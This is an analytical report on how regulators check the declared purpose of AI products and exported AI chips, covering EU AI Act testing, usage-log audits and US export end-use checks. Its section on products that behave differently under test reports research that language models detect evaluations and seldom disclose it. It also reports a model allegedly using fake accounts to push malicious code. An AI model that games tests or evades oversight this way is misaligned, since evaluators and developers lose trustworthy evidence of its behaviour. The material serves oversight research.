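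Blocking intimate images of people who have not consented takes almost nothing of value from legitimate users. Hiring, however, is lawful, and the Act regulates it without banning it. Comparing documents is also useful for much more than hiring. Large companies might manage the extra duties, but small developers would struggle, as would those that release their models openly and have little control over later use.

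A narrower extension looks more promising. The law could disregard the declared purpose where a product performs a listed use by default or through a dedicated function. That would cover a tool that sorts every batch of CVs by suitability, but not a chatbot that does so only when a user asks. Providers would respond by giving the function a vaguer name, but an inspector could still test what it does.

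### Products that behave differently when tested

Functional tests rely on a product behaving the same way for an inspector as for any other user. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known exception. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to detect laboratory emissions tests. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

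The CV company could do something similar with one line of code that hides the match score from any account registered to a public authority. The authority can get around this by using a covert account or, better, by uploading the same CVs through both an official account and a covert one and comparing the outputs. A score that appears only in the covert account suggests concealment. Companies sometimes release functions to a few customers at a time, so the authority should repeat the comparison with several accounts of each kind before accusing the company.

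A further difficulty is that AI models may recognise a test without being programmed to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best. All of those models now have stronger successors.

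The lab Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise evaluations, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly the American level within a few months.

Testers also cannot rely on a model to say when it has noticed that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. AISI warned in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

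There is less evidence on how recognition changes behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that such awareness shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but objects that the company barely estimates the direction or size of the effect. Anthropic and UK AISI, which both had good access, tested several models after Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real developer. They could not agree whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

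These findings concern safety tests, in which a model may have learned that good behaviour matters, so they apply only partly to tests of purpose. A model that suspects it is being tested has no obvious reason to stop comparing CVs with job advertisements. Such suspicion is a more serious problem where a provider relies on refusals, for instance by claiming that its chatbot declines to rank applicants. The chatbot might refuse when given 60 pairs of invented programmers, which look like a test, but comply when a recruiter pastes in real applications.

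If the chatbot ranks applicants even in an obvious test, the authority has its evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, similarly advise evaluators to count undesired behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. A refusal in such a test is less informative, because the chatbot may respond differently to real users.

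Unannounced tests hide who is asking, but the questions can still look artificial. The authority can make them less so by using untidy, realistic CVs, spreading them over several weeks and mixing them with ordinary requests. It still won't see a version made for one large customer, and an online product can change the day after the test. Recording the date, account, settings and any version number at least documents what the product did at the time. The nearest equivalent to driving the Volkswagen on the road is to compare the test results with logs from real customers.

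### How much access an audit needs

Deeper access takes up an authority's time and leads to legal disputes, and recent experiments suggest that it is much more necessary for some questions than for others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, how much of the audited model it could access and how many queries it could make.

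| Audit question | Without the model's internal layers | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | Accurate with enough queries and a large enough auditor | More queries and a larger auditor |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | No better than guessing from predictions alone (AUROC about 0.50) | Access to the internal layers |
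| Is a language model's reply a lie? | AUROC 0.90 with 3,000 examples | One internal layer: 0.92 with 100 examples, 0.98 with 3,000 |

The paired test on the CV tool resembles the first question. The outputs contain the answer, so an authority with a limited budget should spend it on testing more CVs before trying to force the company to hand over the weights. The second question resembles an official demonstration in which the company supplies the results. In the experiment, no number of extra queries helped with that question, because the developer chose plausible false answers. But a regulator can also buy the product covertly, which was not part of the experiment, so that the company does not know which answers to falsify.

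The numbers may not carry over to real products. The first two experiments used small classifiers with only five input features. In the third, auditors that had learned to detect one kind of lie had an average AUROC of 0.99 on that kind but 0.67 on other kinds, even with full access. A lie detector that works on one company's model might therefore fail on another's.

Goyal and colleagues mention an experiment that comes closer to the problem of an undeclared purpose. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison alone does not show which made the difference.

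*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers often limit outside auditors to submitting inputs and reading outputs, and can refuse even that. When METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), it worked solely from that report, and Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed these terms and said that Anthropic had made no redactions. Market surveillance authorities have legal powers that such reviewers lack, but may have fewer people able to use them. Under Regulation 2019/1020, the Commission can designate public laboratories to test products for these authorities.

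*Frontier AI Auditing* also separates access to a model's internals from "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, documentation, logs and other company records. The second kind is usually more useful for questions of purpose, because a design document or a set of labels shows what the company was trying to produce, while weights show what training produced. None of these shows how customers use the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests.

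## Finding out how the system is actually used

Tests on the CV tool can show that its match score compares applicants with a job, but not whether employers use the score to decide whom to interview. To find that out, the authority needs the records that the provider and its 300 customers create in their daily work.

### Which records exist and who has them

The AI Act's record-keeping duties apply mainly to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires providers to build these systems to automatically log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. In Osborne Clarke's text, a substantial modification can be an unplanned change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, so a proper log should help reveal a new use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

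The Act prescribes particular log entries, such as the time of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification. The provider of a hiring tool has more freedom and might log times and error codes but not whether a recruiter sorted applicants by score.

Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to run post-market monitoring, collecting and reviewing customers' experience so that they can correct faults. Providers must report serious incidents to the authority, including breaches of EU fundamental rights law. A report that the CV tool had unlawfully rejected women would also show that the tool was being used to reject applicants.

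A provider that denies its system is high-risk will probably do none of this, so records are likely to be thinnest where the classification is disputed. If the authority later proves that the system was high-risk, the missing logs are a further breach, but the authority still cannot recover information that was never logged. These duties do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

Companies keep other records for commercial reasons or under other laws:

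| Record | Who has it | What it could show about the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Server and API logs (an API is a connection through which one program calls another) | The CV company; the company whose language model it uses | Whether employers open the ranked list; what the tool asks the model to do |
| Billing records | The CV company | Whether employers pay per page converted or per vacancy |
| Support tickets | The CV company; employers | Questions about sorting by score, and the answers |
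| Recruitment procedures and training slides | Employers | An instruction such as "invite the ten highest scores" |
| Data protection records | Employers | The purpose for which they process applicants' data |

The authority can demand records from employers as well as from the provider, because the AI Act extends the general market surveillance powers to deployers. Some employers will already have a summary, such as the reports announced in Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026), which show business customers what work is happening and where. Such a report might reveal that recruiters are screening candidates with a general chatbot, even if the employer never approved it.

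To find out whether the match score influences decisions, an inspector can compare it with the interview list. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and all ten interviewees come from the 100 with the highest scores. If interviews were unrelated to the score, the chance of that would be less than one in a million. But a recruiter who never looked at the score might still choose many of the same people, because both favour qualified applicants. A log showing that nobody had opened the other 300 CVs would be stronger evidence.

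### How to classify a million sessions

No authority can read every session of a widely used product, so it needs software to sort them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to find out what people do with its chatbot, Claude. An auditor could follow much the same steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw sessions at random from a fixed period.
2. **Label.** Have a language model describe each session, for example by the task the user set, and tell it to leave out private details.
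3. **Group.** Convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then use a clustering algorithm to group similar descriptions.
4. **Summarise.** Have a model write a title and short summary for each group, and arrange the groups from general to specific.
5. **Review.** Have people examine the groups that look suspicious.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. Another model then reads the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information.

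In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. The accuracy figure is only for topics, which are easier to recognise than purposes because recruiters and job seekers can make the same request. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot determine what users intend, and they treat its output as leads that need further investigation.

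When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it never analyses the behaviour of a particular individual or customer. An authority could use similar aggregate results to estimate what share of the CV tool's sessions involve ranking applicants, but it would need results linked to accounts to find out which employers use the tool this way.

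An auditor who already knows which use is in dispute can also replace the open-ended grouping with a fixed list. Anthropic's 2025 Economic Index similarly used Clio to match conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks. A market surveillance authority could take its list of uses from Annex III. Open-ended grouping is better at finding uses that nobody thought to list.

Outsiders have recently had some access to such data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies for Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic manually reviewed every cluster of conversations before sharing it. The company collected the data itself and excluded its business and API customers. A regulator would want to change both arrangements, because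 a company under investigation should not choose the sample, and employers and banks are more likely than consumers to use a system for high-risk purposes.

Microsoft researchers have also studied real conversations with the chatbot Bing Copilot. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) explains that automatic filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses before the researchers received the data. They analysed only the classifiers' outputs and other measurements, and published only figures that covered more than 200 users.

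### The false alarm problem

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if the use it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000,000 sessions, of which 0.1% serve a purpose other than the declared one. The classifier flags 95% of those sessions (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the others (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the declared purpose | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
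| Within the declared purpose | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 9% of the flagged sessions are outside the declared purpose. A reviewer who takes two minutes per flagged session would need about 365 hours, and would spend most of that time reading the private sessions of customers who had done nothing wrong.

Some kinds of misuse are much rarer than 0.1%. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations contained requests that broke the company's election rules. At that rate, the same classifier would find 19 real cases in a million conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

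A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If another classifier with the same accuracy examined the 10,940 flagged sessions, and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 900 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. But two classifiers often misclassify the same material. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for CV advice, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information, and a second model might make the same mistake for that reason.

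Counting flags per account can work better. Suppose the million sessions come from 1,000 customers with 1,000 sessions each, and one customer is responsible for all the off-purpose use. That customer would have about 950 flags, while the others would have about ten each. Nobody would need to read a conversation to see which account to investigate. The method fails if every customer has one off-purpose session, because no account then stands out.

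An authority that only wants to know how common off-purpose use is can correct for false alarms arithmetically:

share = (flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (1.094% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the false alarm rate. If the rate were really 1.1% and the authority assumed 1%, the estimate would be about 0.2%, twice the true figure.

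False alarms matter much less when regulators are checking whether the provider's own declaration is false. If the CV tool is really a selection tool, perhaps 60% of its sessions involve ranking applicants. The classifier would then flag 570,000 of those sessions and only 4,000 others, so more than 99% of its flags would be correct. A random sample of 400 sessions would be enough to estimate the share that involve ranking to within about five percentage points, and two officials could label the sample by hand in a few days. Large-scale classification is mainly useful for finding a few customers who misuse an honestly described product.

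### Microsoft's review of Azure

The Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, shows how much a supplier can learn without looking at its customer's data. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) reported on an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and they found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

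On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft's terms forbid this use, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's cloud storage and AI services (see also Reuters, 2025).

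Microsoft's investigators could see financial statements, internal documents, messages, the ministry's use of AI services and how much storage it was using in the Netherlands. They did not open the stored files, because the company had promised customers not to. The military knew what the files contained. The journalists had sources outside Microsoft, and Smith acknowledged that the company could not obtain those sources' information without breaking its privacy commitments.

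The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that the system had allegedly been storing calls since 2022. If so, it was already running when the first review found nothing. Storage figures are consistent with many lawful activities, so investigators may not recognise a forbidden use until somebody tells them what to look for. According to The Decoder, Microsoft also examined whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters, which suggests that some of the missing information may have been inside the company.

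Microsoft said in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that Covington & Burling's findings had not changed. The company promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts and has given employees a new way to report concerns, anonymously if they wish. These steps should bring in the kind of tip that the first review lacked. They do less to address customers that move to another provider and, according to press reports at the time, the ministry planned to transfer the data to a competitor.

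### Anthropic and the strike on Iran

Anthropic knew even less about how a military customer used its product. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 120 children, according to Amnesty International. US forces were choosing targets with the help of the software company Palantir's Maven system, which uses Claude among other AI tools. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

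Amodei also said he thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. The objection is sound, because Amodei had no records to show whether the military had kept to Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic had made a similar point in April, when it told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models, and no way to shut them down, once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The filing was meant to rebut the government's claim that Anthropic posed a security risk, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, so the company had a reason to stress how little control it had. Amodei's answer in June is more persuasive because it was embarrassing to give.

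Anthropic could see far more when a hostile user worked through an ordinary account. In September, the company said it had disrupted an Iran-linked account that was using Claude to develop targeting recommendations against US naval assets, according to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). Anthropic could tell what the account was trying to produce, but not whether Iranian forces had used any of it in an operation. Likewise, conversation logs for the CV tool can show that a recruiter asked for a ranking, but not who got the job.

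### Where the logs run out

A provider may have no useful record of a customer's work, and an inspector must then look elsewhere:

| Situation | Why the provider's logs fail | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Anyone can download the model and run it without contacting its developer | The deployer's own logs and procedures |
| Software on the customer's servers | The provider may receive no data about use | The customer's servers; update and support requests |
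| Reseller | Many users appear as one customer | The reseller's customer list and invoices |
| Classified work | The customer will not disclose records | Inspectors with security clearance; whistleblowers |
| Task split between several products | No supplier sees the whole task | The customer's workflow |
| False account details | The logs are accurate but name the wrong user | Payment data; links between accounts |

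Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies that copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, often through networks of fraudulent accounts that can each look like an ordinary customer. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the amount of data these companies collect by 90% to 99%. But a small customer that lies about its business would leave much less of a pattern to detect.

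Some of these gaps matter less under the AI Act. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers to rank applicants is still a deployer, and the authority can inspect its records. Classified military work is mostly outside the authority's remit anyway, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act insofar as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

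### Objections from privacy and trade secrecy

Usage logs from a hiring tool can contain the CVs of applicants who do not know the tool exists. An authority checking whether an employer treats these applicants fairly might copy their addresses, illnesses and career gaps into another database. Businesses also worry that a provider reading their sessions to check for misuse will learn about their plans and customers.

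Summaries reduce these risks but do not remove them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that private details can leak from summaries like Clio's despite several layers of protection. An outside audit of Anthropic's 2026 pilot found no way to identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the auditors assumed too weak an adversary. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told Annamalai's team it was exploring further safeguards.

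An authority can avoid much of this problem by asking for counts of sessions instead of written summaries. To check the CV tool, it needs to know how many sessions convert a document and how many rank applicants. Some analysis systems, such as URANIA, also offer mathematical guarantees of privacy, which Clio does not. Someone still has to read at least a small sample of real sessions to check the labels.

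Another answer is to leave the records with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a service, due to start in phases this autumn, that detects misuse while storing the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Customers that had insisted on Anthropic keeping none of their data would then have their own records. This would help an authority, but it might have to request the records from hundreds of employers, some of which would have reasons to delete them.

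Providers can also object that logs reveal trade secrets, such as their prompts and customer lists. The Act already requires authorities to keep such information confidential. An inspector can protect it further by running the classifier on the provider's premises and taking away only the totals. The inspector then has to make sure that the provider has not left out sessions that show undeclared uses, and billing records are a simple way to check. If the provider charged for 1,000,000 sessions but produces logs for 800,000, it needs to account for the missing 200,000.

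The privacy objection is stronger against permanent monitoring of every customer than against a single sample taken because the authority has reason to suspect a product. Microsoft's restraint protected its customer's privacy but left the contents of the files unknown. An authority with legal powers and a duty of confidentiality can justify looking at some content when a supplier acting on its own might not be able to.

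### Who changed the purpose?

If employers are ranking applicants with the CV tool, the authority still has to decide who owes the provider's duties. Under Article 25(1), which the European Commission summarises in paragraph 14 of its draft guidelines, a deployer or other third party can take them on by:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
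- changing the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that starts ranking applicants with a tool really meant only for converting CVs could become a provider, because it has changed the tool's purpose. But if the CV company intended the tool for ranking all along, the tool was already high-risk and the company still has the provider's duties. Unless the authority has records that show what happened, a false declaration could therefore shift those duties to customers that did exactly what the company's sales staff suggested.

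The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's materials, so it is less clear what an employer would have to do to change it. Adopting a written procedure for ranking applicants seems to change the purpose, but a recruiter glancing at the score once probably does not. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain the three cases in more detail.

For the CV tool, the records might look like this:

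| Record | Suggests a false declaration | Suggests a change by the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | 270 of 300 employers sort by score in the first month | Four employers start doing so two years later |
| Settings | The tool sorts by score unless told otherwise | The employer exports the scores and sorts them in a spreadsheet |
| Support tickets | Staff explain how to make a shortlist | Staff reply that the terms forbid it |
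| Billing | The price depends on the number of vacancies | The price depends on the number of pages |
| Employer's procedure | Copies the provider's training slides | A recruiter wrote it without the provider's help |

Widespread use does not prove intent, because 270 employers could each discover that a score is useful for choosing applicants. It also does not fit easily into the Act's definition of intended purpose, which refers to information from the provider. Support tickets can contain that information. Article 3(15) defines instructions for use as information the provider gives deployers about, in particular, a system's intended purpose and proper use. A support email that tells an employer how to shortlist with the score arguably meets that definition, even if the official manual mentions only document conversion.

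The dates of the evidence matter as much as its content. An email about shortlisting sent in the month of the launch points to a false declaration. If the company instead refused to help with shortlisting for two years and then added a "top ten" button, the duties may be divided. An employer that was ranking applicants in a spreadsheet before the button existed may have taken on the provider's duties for its own use, while the company is responsible for the version with the button.

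## Checking the declared end use of exported AI chips

BIS, the US export licensing office, cannot order a data centre in Malaysia or Shanghai to show how it uses exported chips, whereas an EU authority can order an employer to show how it uses a CV-screening tool. BIS relies on the exporter's declaration, the shipping records and, if the foreign company lets an American officer in, the results of a visit.

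### From classification to site visit

An export of AI chips can involve these steps:

1. The exporter classifies the item. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes.
2. The exporter checks Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts certain end uses and end users. Part 744 can require a licence for goods that would otherwise need none, for example if the exporter knows they are for a weapons programme or for a company on the Entity List, BIS's public list of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy.
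3. The buyer may have to sign a statement about who will use the goods and for what.
4. BIS decides on the licence. It may first order a pre-licence check, in which an official visits the foreign company to find out whether it is genuine. The licence can carry conditions, such as a ban on resale.
5. The exporter ships the goods and files an electronic record of their description, value and recipient.
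6. BIS may order a post-shipment verification, in which an officer visits the recipient to see whether the goods are there and in their declared use.

An exporter that thinks it needs no licence ships without applying for one, though BIS can still check the goods afterwards. The exporter cannot rely on the buyer's signed certification alone. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that in recent enforcement cases a buyer's certification did not outweigh signs that it was false.

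BIS calls both kinds of visit end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how they work. A specialist uses shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports to pick a shipment, then asks the exporter for the invoice, the transport documents and, if possible, pictures of the product. BIS notifies the foreign company or its government. An officer makes the visit and recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

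| Rating | What the officer found | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The recipient is using the goods in line with the licence and the regulations | No further action |
| Unfavourable | Signs of a breach, such as an unauthorised use or diversion to another user or place | BIS puts the parties on its internal watch list and opens an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused or could not account for the goods | BIS puts the parties on the watch list and may add them to its public Unverified List |

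A company on the watch list gets closer scrutiny when it next appears in a licence application. Putting a company on the Unverified List also warns other exporters and stops them from using licence exceptions for sales to it. An unverified rating does not prove a breach, because the company may have moved or its government may have blocked the visit.

### What an officer can learn from a server rack

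Suppose an exporter declares that 64 servers, each with eight AI chips, will detect card fraud for a Malaysian bank. An officer who visits the bank can count the servers, compare their serial numbers with the invoice and see whether they are connected and running. If 20 are missing, or the address is a mobile phone shop, the officer has strong evidence against the declaration. An engineer can check that a server is not an empty casing by opening it or having it list its chips.

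The officer cannot see what work the servers do. A rack running fraud detection looks and sounds like one training a language model for a weapons laboratory. Power use shows how hard the chips are working but not for what purpose, and the operator chooses the names of the running programs. To find out who uses the servers remotely, the officer has to ask for contracts, customer lists and access logs, all of which the operator controls.

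Because BIS announces its visits, a dishonest operator has time to pause a job or bring back servers it has moved, and can move them again after the officer leaves. Technical checks of a chip's location could help detect these moves between visits.

A favourable rating is therefore good evidence that the recipient had the goods on the day of the visit, but weak evidence of how it uses them. BIS's definition of the rating refers to full compliance in use, which is more than an officer can normally observe in a data centre.

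### The June 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (23 June 2026) examined every post-shipment verification that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 (October 2019 to September 2024).

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Exports per verification (rounded) |
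|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

The export totals cover all kinds of goods, so they are a poor measure of how often BIS checks AI chips. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the May audit, pointing out that most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that some, such as farm products, have little need for a national security inspection.

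BIS's handling of the checks it had already chosen to make is harder to excuse. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in its case system months or years later. BIS had never carried out 23 of these, so the table overstates the number of visits, which was at most 619. The 23 checks concerned goods worth $1.75 million in total. At BIS's request, the auditors blacked out the types of goods in the public version, so readers cannot tell whether any were AI chips.

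In most of the other 76 open cases, an officer had made the visit but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS requires the specialist to do this within ten days after the officer reports a favourable result and within five days after any other result. Half of the 76 cases had been open for more than a year, and eight of those for at least two years.

In 13 of the 76 cases, the result was unsatisfactory but BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list. In five, it had not opened an investigative lead. An American exporter could have kept selling to these companies, and a licensing official would have seen no warning. BIS dealt with the 13 cases only after the audit.

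BIS managers did not know about the 99 cases until auditors from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General told them. The case system cannot send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each file to find out whether it is overdue. The auditors recommended routine monitoring and regular reports to the head of export enforcement. BIS accepted both recommendations but rejected the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. It also said the current administration was fixing weaknesses left by the previous one. The auditors replied that these checks are BIS's main way of verifying that buyers use exports as intended.

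### The May 2026 audit on Russia and Belarus

Few companies in the May audit were in Russia or Belarus. BIS refuses nearly all sensitive exports to those two countries, so it looks for goods that might reach them through other countries. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, it made 676 checks mainly related to Russia and Belarus, and rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

Only 5.6% of the checks were unfavourable, and officers could not complete another 13.9%. BIS cited the combined share, almost 20%, as evidence that the checks worked. It had picked these shipments because they looked risky, so neither figure estimates how common diversion is. The figures do show that officers often find something worth pursuing when they visit a suspicious recipient.

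BIS did not always follow up on unfavourable or unverified end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. For the 94 unverified checks, BIS had left 15 entities off the watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One addition took 706 days. In one case, a company had ignored the request for a visit and had no premises at its supposed Hong Kong address. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

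The auditors also looked for the evidence behind the ratings. In 111 of the 157 checks they reviewed, the case system lacked shipping records or material the officer had collected, such as photographs. BIS staff found more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not find even the officer's report. A supervisor who sees only a summary cannot tell whether the officer compared serial numbers or only spoke with a manager.

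Most of the specialists who chose which shipments to check did not know about or use the main guide for doing so. One searched shipments from the past 12 months and another went back five years. They worked largely with spreadsheets and manual searches of millions of records, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

BIS accepted four of the auditors' six recommendations, including written procedures, training and better supervision of follow-up. It declined to study the cost of automated tools because it was already working on such tools, and the auditors accepted that reason. It also refused to assess how many risky shipments it should check.

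### Officers and money

During the two years covered by the May audit, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations, and made 2,988 end-use checks worldwide. Agents travelling from the United States made some of these checks. If the 12 people posted abroad had made all of them, each would have averaged about 125 a year, or more than two a week, across several countries.

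Congress has since provided money to hire more officers for poorly covered locations, according to the May audit, which does not give the number. BIS may find it harder to keep other staff. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a July 2026 letter that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). That figure covers the whole department, and Warren asked BIS how many of its own employees had left. She also wrote that the average licence decision took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and that BIS had made no additions to the Entity List since 9 October 2025.

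BIS's shortage of money predates the current administration. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (December 2024) reported that BIS's funding had barely grown since 2010, although its work had increased sharply, and that its core computer systems dated from 2006. But the shortage doesn't fully explain the failures in the audits. Flying an officer to Hong Kong is expensive, but putting a company on a watch list after it refuses the visit takes a few minutes.

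### Front companies, new labels and dummy servers

A smuggler can avoid most of the procedure by never applying for a licence. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors alleged that the four used a front company called Janford Realtor, which had never taken part in a property deal. An official making a pre-licence check would probably have questioned why a property company needed AI chips, but BIS makes these checks only when somebody applies.

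Searches of shipping records miss chips that have been relabelled. In December 2025, the US Justice Department made public Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation centred on Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to court documents, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using paperwork that misstated the contents and recipients.

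Prosecutors charged two other men in the same operation. According to the charges, intermediaries bought chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. Workers in US warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with the name "Sandkyan" and prepared the chips for export as ordinary computer parts. Unlike the facts Hsu admitted, these were allegations when the department announced them. If they are true, a BIS specialist searching export records for AI chips would not have found these shipments.

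In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. They did not charge Super Micro itself. According to the indictment, the defendants set out non-working dummy servers for inspectors to count after the real ones had gone to China. If the allegation is true, counting casings and labels is not enough, and officers should switch on or open a random sample.

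The Megaspeed case, which involves a data centre company in Singapore, is at an earlier stage. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that US officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and feared that chips had gone to restricted destinations. The officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Officials later inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Megaspeed has promised to cooperate (Scripps News, *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation*, 2026). Public Trust Tracker had found no public charges by 1 December (*Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its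 transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026).

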